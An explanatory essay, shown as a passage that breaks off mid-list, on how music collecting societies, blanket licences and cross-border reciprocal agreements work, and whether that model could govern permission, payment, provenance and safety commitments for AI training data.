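# Collecting Societies as a Model for Governing AI Training Data Across Borders

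## Collecting societies, AI training data and the question that joins them

A collecting society licenses the copyrights of many owners together, collects the fees and shares them out among the owners. The best-known ones license music. Societies in different countries have signed contracts that let each license the other's works, so a café owner in Leicester can buy permission to play songs from most of the world with one payment. The societies built this arrangement through contracts rather than a treaty on collective licensing, though it relies on the Berne Convention of 1886, which obliges its member states to protect foreign authors.

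Companies that train general-purpose AI models now copy enormous quantities of text, pictures and sound, often without asking the owners or paying them. Some lawyers, licensing bodies and legislators think collecting societies could help. *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026), on the Kluwer Copyright Blog, reports that on 10 March 2026 the European Parliament passed a resolution that, among other things, urged the European Commission to facilitate voluntary collective licences for generative AI. There is also a wider hope that collecting societies could work across borders even though countries share no law on AI training, because private bodies in music set up a worldwide system through contracts without waiting for a shared law.

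### Copyright stops at the border

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights, each of which lets the owner authorise or forbid a particular use of a work. Anyone who makes that use without permission infringes, and the owner can sue. Under the Berne Convention, these uses include copying a work, translating it, broadcasting it and performing music in public.

What people call "the copyright" in a song is a set of separate national rights. The songwriter holds a French right under French law, a Japanese right under Japanese law, and so on. Different people can own the rights for different countries, and a court ruling in one country does not bind courts in another.

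National treatment makes this patchwork usable. In its *Summary of the Berne Convention*, the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, lists this rule first among the treaty's principles. Each member state must give works from other member states the same protection it gives its own nationals' works, so a Kenyan songwriter whose song plays in Lyon has the protection that French law gives a French songwriter. Two other rules matter nearly as much. Protection is automatic, so an author need not register anything, and it does not depend on whether the work is protected in its home country, apart from a possible exception for how long protection lasts. Members of the World Trade Organization must follow all three rules even if they never joined Berne.

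Berne gave the Kenyan songwriter a right against every café in Lyon and no practical means of finding those cafés, let alone billing them.

### One café, one licence

A British café that plays recorded music can need several permissions for a single track, because songwriters and publishers hold rights in the song, while record companies and performers hold separate rights in the recording. Instead of dealing with each of them, the café owner buys one licence from PPL PRS, a company that two collecting societies own in equal shares. PRS for Music represents the songwriters' side, and PPL represents the recording side. The licence covers the vast majority of commercially released music from around the world. In January 2026, PPL PRS gave an example price of £400.81 a year plus tax for a café with up to 30 seats.

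A blanket licence covers every work in a collecting society's repertoire, meaning all the works it can license, for a single fee. Owners, and foreign societies acting for their own members, give the society a mandate, which is the authority to license on their behalf. The fee comes from a published price list, the tariff.

The sums are too small for anyone to do this song by song. A café that plays music for ten hours a day gets through about 170 songs, so the fee works out at roughly two-thirds of a penny per song, split among everyone with a share in it. Writing a letter to collect that wouldn't be worth a songwriter's time. The societies don't log each play in each café. Broadcasters often report track by track, but for small businesses the societies combine details gathered when they sell the licence with market surveys of what such businesses play. They accept that the songwriter's share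 is partly an estimate.

Collective licensing takes some control away from owners. Mihály Ficsor, a former head of the Hungarian authors' society who wrote WIPO's *Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (2022), argues that owners enjoy their rights most fully when they exercise them individually, because they then decide who may use a work and on what terms. Where individual licensing is impracticable, he prefers collecting societies to abolishing the right or reducing it to a right to payment. Café music was an early example of such a case, and an 1847 Paris lawsuit over unpaid café performances led to SACEM, the French music society.

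### How a model uses copied works

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) explains how training sets these weights. Software first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and gives each distinct token a number. The weights start out random, so the network's output is meaningless at first. The developer then feeds in real text. At each position, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and the training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. In *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, the correct token after the second "it was the age of" is "foolishness". The program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct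 token more probable. Mathematically, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct token. After enough repetitions, the network can continue text that was not in its training data, answer questions and translate.

The same principle applies to other media. One method turns pictures into tokens too, and trains the network to predict them from a caption. Another adds random noise to pictures and trains the network to identify the noise, so that it can then generate a new picture from pure noise. A later training stage uses much smaller, carefully chosen sets of examples to make the model follow instructions.

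All of this requires copying, because a developer downloads the works, filters and cleans them, merges them into one dataset and moves it to fast storage beside the processors. Jones Day's *U.S. Copyright Office Issues Guidance on Generative AI Training* (2025) quotes the Office's conclusion that these steps "clearly implicate the right of reproduction". Whether a developer needs permission still depends on each country's exceptions, and the conclusion leaves open whether the finished model contains copies. Several AI companies told the Office that a model holds only statistical patterns. Meta cited a study that put one model's rate of memorisation at about one percent, and the Office answered that one percent may not be trivial when the dataset holds more than 200 million documents.

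According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company trained that model on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video, some of it as transcripts and captions. These are the highest ranges on an official form, so the true figures could be far higher. At 1.3 tokens per word, ten trillion tokens equal about 77 million novels of 100,000 words each.

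One of OpenAI's sources is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use. Common Crawl announced that its November 2026 edition holds 2.2 billion pages. Its *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that an edition from earlier in the year drew on 33.6 million registered domains. The number of domains is only a rough guide to the number of owners, since one company may run hundreds of sites and one forum may carry the posts of a million people, but it suggests the order of magnitude. Because copyright arises automatically, an original forum post is protected just as a novel is, and no register lists who wrote it.

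Meta told the Copyright Office that finding the owners of material such as internet reviews would be impossible. Getty Images replied that developers can already license content in bulk. Both may well be right, because Getty licenses professionally managed photographs, while Meta was describing casual text that nobody manages.

### The proposal and its three tasks

The case for using collecting societies for AI training data starts from a similarity between the café and the developer. Both want many works, each worth little to them individually, from owners all over the world. Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, suggest that a developer training on millions of books could take a blanket licence from a society that represents authors and publishers. They add that societies can coordinate across borders, whereas court rulings cannot cross them. Their publisher, the Copyright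 Clearance Center, sells collective licences and so has an interest in this argument, though that does not make it a bad one. Fagan (2026) treats licensing as a tool of governance as well as a way to pay people, with the aim of keeping developers supplied with good material without destroying the incentive to produce it.

"Governing training data" covers quite different kinds of tasks, and some people hope to extend the collecting-society model to the conduct of AI developers as well. Three tasks need to be distinguished.

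Collecting societies already handle permission and payment for music. Owners want a say in how their work is used and a fee for it, developers want lawful access, and a society lets the two sides make a single deal.

Data provenance is the record of where training data came from, who holds rights in it and what changes it went through. Well-meaning developers can get these facts wrong, partly because many start from datasets that someone else assembled. The Pile, a public collection used to train several language models, included 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source, so anyone who trained on the whole collection also trained on those books. Cleaning can also erase part of the record, because the software that strips menus and buttons from a web page sometimes strips the author's name as well. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (2026), a piece on the OECD's AI site, points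 out that training data is subject to rules on personal data and trade secrets as well as copyright. A developer could hold a valid copyright licence for a page and still have no right to use the medical details on it.

Safety commitments are an AI developer's stated promises to test for, limit or report dangerous capabilities in its models. The comparison with music is weaker here because a member of the public whom a dangerous model might harm has nothing to license or withhold, unlike an author whose book goes into a dataset. A body that enforced safety commitments would borrow the collecting society's form (private membership, contracts across borders, something valuable to refuse to those who break the rules) without the property right on which it is based. Gervais and Finlay argue only for permission and payment, and their reasons do not automatically apply to safety.

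### Four conditions

The music system seems to rest on four conditions, and a scheme for AI would need some version of each.

A collecting society has bargaining power only if it holds a legal right that users would otherwise infringe. A café pays for a music licence because playing music without one is unlawful. If it were lawful, payment would be voluntary. For AI, whether such a right exists is the most contested point, since some countries let developers copy works for training without asking, or let them do so unless the owner objects in advance. According to a policy brief from King's College London, owners have to find infringing uses, object on site after site and pay for enforcement themselves. Gervais and Finlay reply that a licence has value even where the law is unclear, because it gives the developer certainty. That is true, but a developer will pay less for certainty the more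 confident it is of winning in court.

Collecting societies depend on someone being able to observe the use. Anyone in a café can hear whether music is playing, but AI training happens inside a data centre, and the resulting model contains no list of the works used. Since 2025, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) has set a minimum for what developers publish about their training data in the EU. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the Irish research group AI Accountability Lab, found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, published a few weeks later, gives categories such as "legal and government resources".

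To meet this condition, a society has to know both that a use took place and whose works to pay for. The café case shows that rough surveys can be enough to decide whose works to pay for, but it does not suggest that a society can do without knowing that a use took place.

A collecting society works only if both owners and users benefit from joining. Songwriters join because they would collect almost nothing alone, and cafés buy licences because the repertoire is nearly complete, so each side's participation depends on the other's. The Kluwer post doubts that AI licensing can get both sides to join. Voluntary schemes cover only owners who hear of them and sign up, so the repertoire stays incomplete and gives developers little security. Owners with the most to sell can also license directly. OpenAI has made deals with News Corp, the Financial Times and others, and the post cites a count of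 more than 79 direct licensing agreements worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025. A society left with the works nobody else wanted to license would have a weak bargaining position. The problem is harder for safety commitments, because a developer that joins accepts limits without an obvious benefit in return.

An outside authority must supervise the body. A complete repertoire tends to mean one society per country, which leaves both the café and the songwriter without an alternative. Ficsor, who ran a collecting society and defends such societies throughout the WIPO handbook, regards many of them as natural monopolies. He advises against forcing competition on them and says that the law must instead provide adequate measures against abuse. Outside supervision matters even more for any body that AI developers might set up to police their own safety commitments, since it would have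 to judge the companies paying for it.

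## How a collecting society turns many rights into one licence

### The dinner at Les Ambassadeurs

In 1847 the French songwriter Ernest Bourget heard musicians playing his work at Les Ambassadeurs, a concert café on the Champs-Élysées that had paid him nothing for it. He went to court with two colleagues, Paul Henrion and Victor Parizot. Accounts of the dispute differ. In the WIPO handbook, Ficsor writes that the three men ate at the café and refused to pay the bill until the café paid them. According to *The History of Collective Management*, published by CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, they asked the court either to ban the performances or to make the café pay for each one. They won, and appeal decisions in 1848 and 1849 upheld the ruling.

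Cafés in Marseille, Lyon and Lille were probably playing the same songs, and three men in Paris couldn't visit them all. French authors, composers and publishers set up SACEM in 1851 to visit venues on their behalf.

French playwrights already had a society, which grew out of a protest Beaumarchais organised in 1777 over pay at the Comédie-Française. It negotiated general terms with theatres and collected the money, but each playwright still decided which theatres could stage a play. This was manageable because each production was a large deal with one theatre. Café performances of songs were too numerous and earned too little each for songwriters to approve them individually, so SACEM had to grant permission as well.

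### Gathering the rights

A new society has no rights to license until owners give it mandates. *Educational Material on Collective Management of Copyright and Related Rights* (Koskinen-Olsson and Lowe, 2012) explains that a music society's authority comes from its agreements with composers, publishers, performers and record companies, and that the rights these agreements transfer differ by country. In some countries, a statute adds to them. The agreements usually exclude operas and musicals, because publishers can license those one production at a time.

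Rights owners can be slow to join a collecting society. *Music Copyright after Collectivisation* (Bellido and Macmillan, 2016) describes how slowly Britain's Performing Right Society (PRS) built its repertoire. Many composers distrusted the society because a group of publishers, led by William Boosey of Chappell & Co., had started it in 1914. In 1917 a letter to *The Times* set Edward Elgar and other composers against it. Publishers held out too, including Boosey's family firm. Some of them feared that charging for performances would discourage musicians from buying scores. Novello & Co., a large classical publisher, joined only in 1936.

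Radio seems to have changed many minds about joining the society. The BBC took one of the society's first major licences in the 1920s and repeatedly asked barristers what would happen if it went without one. This single large user, unsure of its legal position, did much to make membership worthwhile.

### One price for everything

The society next publishes a tariff, which may be a flat fee or a share of the user's sales. In the 1980s SACEM charged discothèques 8.25 percent of turnover, including sales tax. Some owners objected that they played mostly British and American records and shouldn't have to pay for the rest, a complaint that reached the EU's highest court. Ficsor thinks they misunderstood the fee, which reflects how much a discothèque depends on music rather than how much of the repertoire it plays, and so is the same whether the records are French or American.

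Under a blanket licence, the café can play any song the licence covers without asking, and one more song costs it nothing. The songwriter can no longer refuse a particular café. If the café bought songs individually, the receipts would show whom to pay, but under a blanket licence the society has to work that out afterwards from reports of use.

The quality of those reports varies widely. The U.S. Copyright Office (2025), in a letter to members of Congress summarising more than 5,000 comments, found that streaming services send detailed logs of billions of performances a year. The logs identify recordings but often don't name the songwriters, so the society still has to match each recording to a song. Television producers supply lists of the music in each programme. For concerts, an association of talent agencies and managers said that ASCAP, a large American society, directly tracks only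 the top 2,500 shows and its rival BMI only the top 300 tours. Bars and shops generally report nothing. BMI argued that tracking every live performance would cost more than the extra royalties it produced.

Societies use samples and analogies where they lack full records of use. *Money in money out*, a 2018 conference paper, gives the example of a society that examines three days of broadcast logs a month. The contents list of PRS for Music's *PRS Distribution Policy* has separate entries for karaoke, aerobics, South Asian restaurants and shops at Christmas. Technology may eventually make some of this guesswork unnecessary. CISAC describes tests by Japan's JASRAC of devices that recognise songs in Tokyo clubs.

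Many societies also count some uses more heavily than others. Inglis calls these adjustments multipliers in *Classical Music Copyright and Collecting Societies*. They can raise the payment for longer works or for performances in certain places. ASCAP, for instance, gives extra weight to concerts in symphony halls.

### Dividing the pot

With a fee and some measure of use, the society can pay its members. The basic rule is

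payment to owner *i* = (*R* − *C* − *D*) × (*wᵢuᵢ* / Σ*wⱼuⱼ*)

Here *R* is the pot of fees collected, *C* is the society's costs, and *D* is any other deduction, such as money for young composers or members in need. Owner *i*'s works are used *uᵢ* times, and *wᵢ* is the average weight the society gives those uses. The denominator sums over all owners, so the fraction is one owner's share of all weighted use. *User-centric revisited*, a 2019 conference paper, says that societies still widely apply the rule pot by pot, for example by sharing television money only among works used on television.

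Suppose a society collects €1,000,000 from small venues. It deducts 12 percent, or €120,000, for costs and nothing else, which leaves €880,000. If the venues played songs a million times and every play counts equally, each play earns €0.88. A songwriter with 20,000 plays receives €17,600, and one with 50 plays receives €44.

Suppose 250,000 of those plays were live and the society decides to count live plays double. The weighted total rises to 1,250,000. A live play then earns about €1.41 and a recorded one about €0.70. The pot hasn't grown, so every multiplier that favours one group reduces what the others receive.

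Sampling can shift money towards popular works on average, and it can also make payments for rarely played works erratic even when the average is right. If a society picks three days at random from a 30-day month and multiplies the plays it records by ten, a song played on a single day has a one in ten chance of being counted. When it is counted, it earns ten times the correct amount, so its average payment is correct. But a writer whose song is played on one day every month has a 28 percent chance (0.9¹²) of earning nothing all year. The writer of a hit, with thousands of plays spread across the month, receives roughly the right sum each time.

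Royalties shift from some writers to others when the society samples plays somewhere other than the venues that paid. Suppose popular works account for 600,000 of the million plays and lesser-known works for 400,000. A full count would give the two groups €528,000 and €352,000. But the society has no reports from these venues, so it uses radio logs, in which popular works make up 90 percent of plays. The popular works then receive €792,000 and the others €88,000. Writers of the lesser-known works earn €0.22 per play instead of €0.88, and the €264,000 they lose goes to writers of the popular works.

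The National Independent Venue Association made a similar complaint to the U.S. Copyright Office, saying that substitute data favours successful songwriters. It cited its own unpublished study, in which 94 percent of songs performed in small venues were by the artists on stage, many of whom belonged to no society. The association's members pay the fees, so they have reason to complain. The societies denied that their methods disadvantage lesser-known writers, and one independent songwriter said that his society had paid him after he sent in his set lists. The Office took no side. Substitute data that contains a larger share of hits than the venues play will shift money towards the writers of those hits, but these comments don't establish how much.

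### Why there is usually one society

Café fees are too small for songwriters to pursue alone. *Compensating Creators of Intellectual Property*, a RAND study by Besen and Kirby (1989), explains collecting societies in general this way. A society can greatly reduce the number of contracts needed. If 10,000 owners each had to license the same 10,000 cafés, they would need 100 million contracts. With a society, each owner and each café signs one contract, for a total of 20,000.

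The saving can matter most to the user. Ficsor notes that when radio began, authors saw little need for collective licensing because there were few stations and these were easy to monitor. Broadcasters needed it because they wanted to play anything at short notice. AI developers are more like those early broadcasters than like cafés, since there are few of them and their difficulty is finding and paying an enormous number of owners.

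This reasoning may also explain why most countries have a single society for songwriters' performing rights. Ficsor argues that these rights are a natural monopoly, meaning a market that one organisation can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Italy got its society in 1882, Spain in 1889 and Germany in 1903, and these monopolies formed without any law requiring them. A second society would need its own offices, staff and inspectors to visit the same cafés, and users would have to negotiate and report twice. A dishonest café could also tell each society that it mostly played the other's music, so both would have to spend more on checking.

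The United States has several societies, and its experience mostly supports him on costs. Television stations told the U.S. Copyright Office that when a fourth society appeared, they had to buy a fourth licence to keep the coverage they previously had with three. Hotels complained that none of the older societies accepted that its own licence was now worth less. This happens partly because many songs have several writers, who may belong to different societies, and each society licenses only its own members' shares. A venue needs a licence from every society with a share in the songs it plays, so a new society tends to add a bill instead of undercutting the others as a rival grocer could.

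Songwriters may still gain from having a choice. The American societies compete for members, and several commenters credited that competition with better payments and service. ASCAP also said that users' bills rose partly because users now pay the true market value of some of the music. The American case is an imperfect test of competition between societies because ASCAP and BMI operate under antitrust orders that do not apply to the newer societies.

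Ficsor himself doesn't extend the thesis to every use. A natural monopoly lasts only as long as the conditions that produce it, and he accepts that online technology can let individuals and competing agencies manage some rights. In *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*, Priest (2021) asks whether music still needs collective licensing at all. A streaming service records exactly what it plays, which removes the cost of sending inspectors into cafés but not the cost of identifying the owners.

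### Giving up the right to refuse

Lawyers distinguish two ways of protecting a right. Under a property rule, anyone who wants to use it must agree a price with the owner, who can refuse. Under a liability rule, a user needs no agreement but must pay a sum that someone else sets. A compulsory licence is a liability rule, because the law gives the permission and an official body sets the fee.

In *Contracting into liability rules*, Merges (1996) argued that owners with strong property rights often create something close to a liability rule for themselves. Companies that trade in rights repeatedly, which he called repeat players, have good reason to build institutions that make trading cheaper. His examples are ASCAP and BMI in music, and car and aircraft patent pools in industry. A songwriter who joins a society legally keeps a property right but accepts a price set by the group and gives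 up the power to refuse a particular café. On this view, a legislature faced with a tangle of rights should leave them strong and let the industry build its own institutions for trading them. Merges therefore opposed a compulsory licence for the multimedia companies of the 1990s.

Merges's evidence had suggested that a wrong price set by statute tends to stay in place, while owners and users can bargain their way out of an awkward property right. In the main reply, *Contracting Around Liability Rules* (2012), Lemley showed that parties bargain around liability rules too. This removes a major reason for thinking that only strong property rights leave room for private deals, though it doesn't make compulsory licences the better choice. *The Winding Stream* (2010), a student note in a Berkeley law journal, argues that a compulsory licence can help bargaining because it makes the parties reveal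 what they think a right is worth.

Merges seems right about how music societies arose, since SACEM followed a court victory and needed no statutory price. But his mechanism depends on repeat players. A music publisher or a newspaper group will pay to build a licensing institution because it will use that institution for decades. Someone who wrote a few forum posts has no such reason, so his argument is more useful for predicting how publishers will respond to AI than how the rest of the web will. The process can also be slow, judging by Britain, where Novello took 22 years to join.

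### What each kind of licence asks of the state

When owners don't all join, the state can leave the gap alone or close it by law.

| Kind of licence | Works it covers | Can an owner refuse? | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Works of owners who gave a mandate, directly or through a foreign society | Yes, by not joining | Provide enforceable rights, courts and supervision |
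| Extended | Those works, plus similar works by owners who never joined | Yes, by opting out | Also pass a law, check that the society represents enough owners, and protect the opt-out |
| Mandatory collective management | All works to which the rule applies | Not individually; the society negotiates | Also require owners to act through a society, and supervise it closely because they can't leave |
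| Compulsory licence | All works the law names | No | Grant the permission itself and provide a way to fix the fee |

Extended licensing, which the Nordic countries developed, starts as an ordinary voluntary licence. A society that represents many owners of one kind of work negotiates terms with a user. The law then applies those terms to owners of similar works who never signed up. They can claim payment on the same basis as members, or withdraw their works. This removes most of the user's risk of being sued by an unknown owner.

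The weak point of extended licensing is that an owner may never hear about the licence. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against a French law that let a society license digital copies of out-of-print books unless the author objected. The court held that authors had to be able to learn individually of the planned use. In 2019, Article 12 of the EU's Digital Single Market Directive gave extended licensing a general legal basis. It requires a representative society, equal treatment for non-members, advance publicity and an easy way to opt out at any time, but not individual notice. It also limits such a licence to the country that allows it.

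Mandatory collective management goes further by taking away the individual owner's choice. The EU uses it for cable companies that relay broadcasts as they air, because a cable company can't get permission from thousands of owners when programmes may change at the last minute. The society can still bargain over the price.

Under a compulsory licence, neither the owner nor the society can refuse, and the society's role may be limited to collecting and distributing the money. The U.S. Copyright Office opposes new licences of this kind except "in exceptional cases, when the marketplace is incapable of working". The Berne Convention also limits them. Apart from special terms for developing countries, Ficsor identifies only two articles that let a state attach such conditions to an exclusive right, one for broadcasting and one for recording music, and both guarantee the author equitable payment.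 A government that wanted a compulsory licence for copying books or web pages to train AI would need to find authority elsewhere in the treaty.

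## How reciprocal agreements built a worldwide licensing network

A new collecting society can license only its own members' works, so a German bar with a licence from one would still infringe copyright whenever it played a French song. Early in the twentieth century, some societies dealt with this by sending agents abroad, which was expensive because the agents duplicated the local society's inspections. Pahlow (2015), in *Industrialised Music Brokers as Competing Market Players*, writes that German composers organised partly to forestall the agents of France's SACEM and the Austrian society AKM.

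Under a reciprocal agreement, each society relies on the other's staff to license its music abroad. SACEM gives GEMA, the main German society, a mandate to license French songs in Germany, and GEMA gives SACEM the same authority over German songs in France. Each collects fees at home and sends the other its share. Once a society has signed such agreements with most of its counterparts, its blanket licence covers most of the world's music, though only for use in its own country.

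### How the network grew

GEMA and AKM formed a joint association in 1916 to sign up users and collect fees. Its stated aim was to make its repertoire something no concert promoter could do without for long. In 1919, according to *How Music Works* (2026), a chapter on Hollywood's film composers, ASCAP and Britain's PRS agreed to represent each other's members. Max Steiner, who joined ASCAP in 1933, nevertheless complained that he earned too little when his films played abroad. The agreement may not have been the cause, because film composers also got only a small share of what ASCAP collected from cinemas.

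According to Ficsor's WIPO handbook, such agreements spread quickly, and the societies came to want a body to coordinate them. In June 1926 delegates from 18 societies met in Paris and founded CISAC. The confederation was largely European at first and later spread to the Americas, Africa and Asia (Oron, *Full text of the opening speech by CISAC Director General Gadi Oron*, 2026). Its 227 member societies in 111 countries now collect more than €14 billion a year (GEMA, *CISAC marks 100 years with landmark General Assembly in Paris*, 2026).

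Music users wanted the network too. In 1930 an association of German music promoters demanded a single German office that would control the world's music through reciprocal contracts, so that one payment would cover everything. Two years later a wider alliance of restaurants, radio, film and record companies asked that collecting societies be required to obtain state approval in return for such a monopoly.

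BIEM, a bureau founded in France in 1929, managed the right to record songs centrally, first for French, German and Italian works and later for nearly all European works. In 1968 it handed management back to national societies, and it now drafts standard contracts that its members use to represent each other, in both directions or in one (BIEM, 2026). Licensing across borders therefore did not have to rely on a web of two-party contracts. A central office suited recording because record companies were few and reported what they pressed, so nobody had to visit thousands of bars to check what they played.

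### What the societies promise each other

CISAC drew up its first model contract in 1936. The contract is a template that binds two societies only once they sign a version of it, filling in details such as their territories. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Collecting Society Practices that Limit the Freedom of Music Authors and Users*, most reciprocal agreements follow the template and its language. This section describes the template's clauses using General Court (2013), an EU judgment in a case about the template, and the 2002 edition of the WIPO handbook, which quotes the template at length.

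The central clause is the mutual mandate, in which each society authorises the other to license public performances of its repertoire, live or recorded, by any technical means already known or "hereafter discovered" while the contract runs. Because the mandate covered future technologies, a society could license a new one without asking a hundred foreign partners for permission. The clause did not specify which society should license a transmission that reaches many countries, a gap that the Sydney and Santiago agreements later tried to fill for satellite and the internet.

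Four further clauses divided the world among the societies. Under Article 6(1), each society names the territory in which it operates, usually its own country. Until May 1996, Article 1 made the mandate exclusive, so once SACEM had given GEMA the German rights, it could not license even its own songs to a bar in Cologne. Article 6(2) prohibits each society from interfering with the other's work in the other's territory. Until June 2004, Article 11(2) prevented a society from accepting, except under certain conditions, an author who already belonged to another society or was a national of a country where another society was active. Together these clauses protected each society from competition for both users and members. The European Commission ruled against the exclusivity and membership clauses in 2008.

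The division is less tidy in the United States, which has several societies. A note in *Verträge mit ausländischen Verwertungsgesellschaften und Inkassoorganisationen*, GEMA's list of its foreign contracts, limits the American society SESAC to GEMA works that SESAC's own members publish in the United States.

Article 3(1) of the contract requires a society to apply the same tariffs, and the same methods of collecting and distributing royalties, to foreign works as to its own. Berne's national treatment rule puts a similar duty on states, but the contract goes a little further. Where local law discriminates against foreign works, the societies promise to uphold solidarity between both sets of members as far as they can when distributing royalties.

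A society can formally comply with this clause and still favour its own members. Ficsor notes in the 2002 edition that some societies could collect fuller reports from venues that play mostly local music, which would bias the sample against foreigners. He considers this a breach of Article 7(1), which requires each society to do its utmost to obtain programmes of all performances and to base its payments on them. He also points out that a society can give extra weight to a kind of music that its own members write more often than foreigners do, such as works based on folklore. The society then applies the same weights to everyone, as the contract requires, but still shifts money towards its own members.

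Article 8 lets a society deduct its administrative costs from foreign royalties, at no higher a percentage than it deducts from its own members' money. If it doesn't raise separate funds for pensions, members in need or the national arts, it may take up to another 10 percent for those purposes. Two societies can agree on a lower figure or on none. Article 9(1) requires a society to pay its partner whenever it pays its own members, at least once a year, and to send the money within 90 days. The template also provides for sanctions against societies that fall behind.

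### From a German bar to a French songwriter

GEMA lists a contract with SACEM. Under its statutes, GEMA applies the same distribution plan to money it collects for foreign societies as to its own members' money. The plan includes sections on cost recovery and on funds for social and cultural purposes (GEMA, 2024).

Suppose German bars pay GEMA €20 million in a year, including €1,000 from a bar in Cologne. GEMA estimates that one French songwriter's songs account for 0.02 percent of all weighted plays in bars. She has no publisher to share her royalties with. These figures are invented, and the example assumes the maximum cultural deduction the contract allows.

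| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Her share of what the bars paid (0.02% of €20 million) | €4,000 |
| GEMA deducts 15% for its costs | −€600 |
| GEMA deducts 10% for social and cultural purposes | −€400 |
| GEMA pays SACEM | €3,000 |
| SACEM deducts 5% for its costs | −€150 |
| SACEM pays her | €2,850 |

The Cologne bar contributed about 14 cents of this, whether or not it ever played her songs. A German songwriter with the same number of plays would receive €3,000, because only one society would deduct costs.

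She also waits longer for the money. If a bar plays her song in January 2026, GEMA might include it in a distribution in July 2027. GEMA then has 90 days to pay SACEM, which might pay her in January 2028, two years after the play.

The €400 deduction is the most debatable line. Ficsor reports that societies spend such deductions partly on health insurance and pensions for national authors and partly on promoting national music, so the songwriter is probably paying into funds she can't use. SACEM may make the same deduction from German songwriters' French royalties, and the two would cancel out if equal sums crossed the border each way, but the sums are seldom equal. A country that imports most of its music can take far more from foreign authors than its own authors give up abroad. In the current edition, Ficsor defends the practice in such countries on the grounds that it improves public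 acceptance of copyright, which foreign authors need there too. That may be true, but a foreign author can't check whether the benefit to her is worth the deduction.

She can't easily check the sample either. If GEMA's data understated plays of French works by a third, SACEM would receive €2,000 for her instead of €3,000, and the statement would show no sign of the error.

### Knowing whose song it is

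Before GEMA can pay SACEM for a song, it has to know that the song belongs to SACEM's repertoire. Many songs share a title and many writers share a name, so the societies use two kinds of number instead. The ISWC, or International Standard Musical Work Code, identifies a song. The IPI, or Interested Parties Information number, identifies a writer, publisher or other party with a stake in it. With both, GEMA can look up a song, find each writer and each writer's society, and split the money. If a French lyricist and a British composer own equal shares, half goes to SACEM and half to PRS.

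Societies once exchanged lists, including a list of owners and the societies they belonged to and a list of the world's most frequently used works. The volume of data was a heavy burden for small societies, and most of it concerned works that nobody was playing, which the trade calls sleeping repertoire. Since October 2004 the societies have used CIS-Net, a network of databases, to exchange information about works in real time (CISAC, *Co-ordination & Co-operation*). In May 2026 CISAC (2026) reported that it had deployed the first stage of a replacement, CIS-Net 2, and that publishers and digital services were making extensive use of its ISWC services.

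By 2002, Ficsor described the documentation of the world's music as, in general, quite complete, but it was still difficult to find out what bars and hotels actually played. For AI training, identifying works is likely to be harder than tracking their use, because a developer can keep an exact list of the files it copied, but forum posts and web pages have no equivalent of the ISWC, the standard code for musical works.

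### What a template saves

If each of CISAC's 227 members signed a contract with every other, there would be 25,651 contracts (227 × 226 / 2). The real number is lower, because some members represent playwrights, film directors or visual artists and do not deal with most music societies. SUISA, the Swiss society, has reciprocal agreements with more than 100 others. If 100 music societies all signed with each other, they would need 4,950 contracts.

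CISAC's template reduces the work on each contract between societies. It doesn't reduce the number of contracts, because CISAC does not act as an intermediary between its members the way a society does between songwriters and cafés. Two societies that start from the template have little to settle beyond their territories and deductions, and an accounts department can deal with a hundred partners under roughly the same rules.

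The system is hard to amend because CISAC can change its template contract in one meeting, but the contracts societies have already signed stay as they are. CISAC dropped the exclusivity clause from the template in 1996, yet in 2008 the European Commission still could not establish with certainty that 17 of the 24 European societies it had investigated had removed the clause from their agreements. A single contract signed by every society would have avoided this, but each change to it would have needed every society's consent.

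### Why a society keeps its promises

CISAC can discipline its members, but most of the pressure to pay comes from the societies' need for one another. GEMA sells German bars a licence covering the world's music. If PRS withdrew its mandate, GEMA could no longer license most British songs, and German songwriters might lose their income from Britain.

Ending a mandate hurts both sides, so the threat to end one works better against some breaches than others. Suppose a foreign society owes PRS €1 million a year. If it pays nothing, PRS loses nothing by ending the mandate, so the threat is believable. If it pays €800,000 and the rest is lost to inflated costs or a skewed sample, ending the mandate would cost PRS the €800,000, so PRS will probably complain but keep the mandate. The strength of the threat also depends on whose songs would be withdrawn. Few bars could do without British and American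 music, but a small country's society might withdraw its repertoire from Germany without any bar noticing.

The European Commission argued in 2008 that each society relied on the others to collect from concerts, discothèques and radio in their countries, and so risked punishment if it broke with country-by-country licensing online. The General Court was not persuaded that the societies had coordinated, and the Commission admitted that it had no emails, letters or minutes showing that they had. Some societies had wanted to abandon the territorial limits and faced possible fines, so they had good reason to hand over evidence of pressure, but none did. Societies clearly depend on one another, but there is little proof that any of them used this dependence to pressure others.

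The court took the societies' argument about inspection more seriously. Someone has to find the bars that play music without a licence. If GEMA spends €100 finding such a bar, sells it a €1,000 licence and keeps 15 percent for costs, it comes out €50 ahead. If the bar could instead buy the same worldwide licence from a cheaper foreign society, GEMA would have spent €100 to find a customer for a rival, and it would soon stop looking. With one licensing society per country, the local society recovers the cost of its inspectors, and foreign songwriters benefit from their work.

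The court held only that the Commission had not shown this explanation to be implausible, so the judgment does not prove that exclusive territories are necessary. The argument also assumes that inspection is local and expensive, which is plainly true for bars.

### Did the societies manage without treaties?

No treaty governs collective licensing. Laakkonen, Nack and colleagues (2023) write in *Collecting societies*, a study paper for the intellectual property association AIPPI, that drafts of WIPO's two 1996 copyright treaties included provisions on it, which that year's diplomatic conference did not approve. Ficsor, a senior WIPO copyright official at the time, cites the committee papers for a different account, which is probably right. He writes that WIPO staff proposed the provisions in February 1992, the expert committee put off discussing them, and WIPO's governing bodies then cut the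 committee's agenda to ten issues that left them out, so governments never voted on them at the conference.

There were five proposals:

- Governments could intervene in a society's fees and licence terms only where this was indispensable to prevent or end actual abuse.
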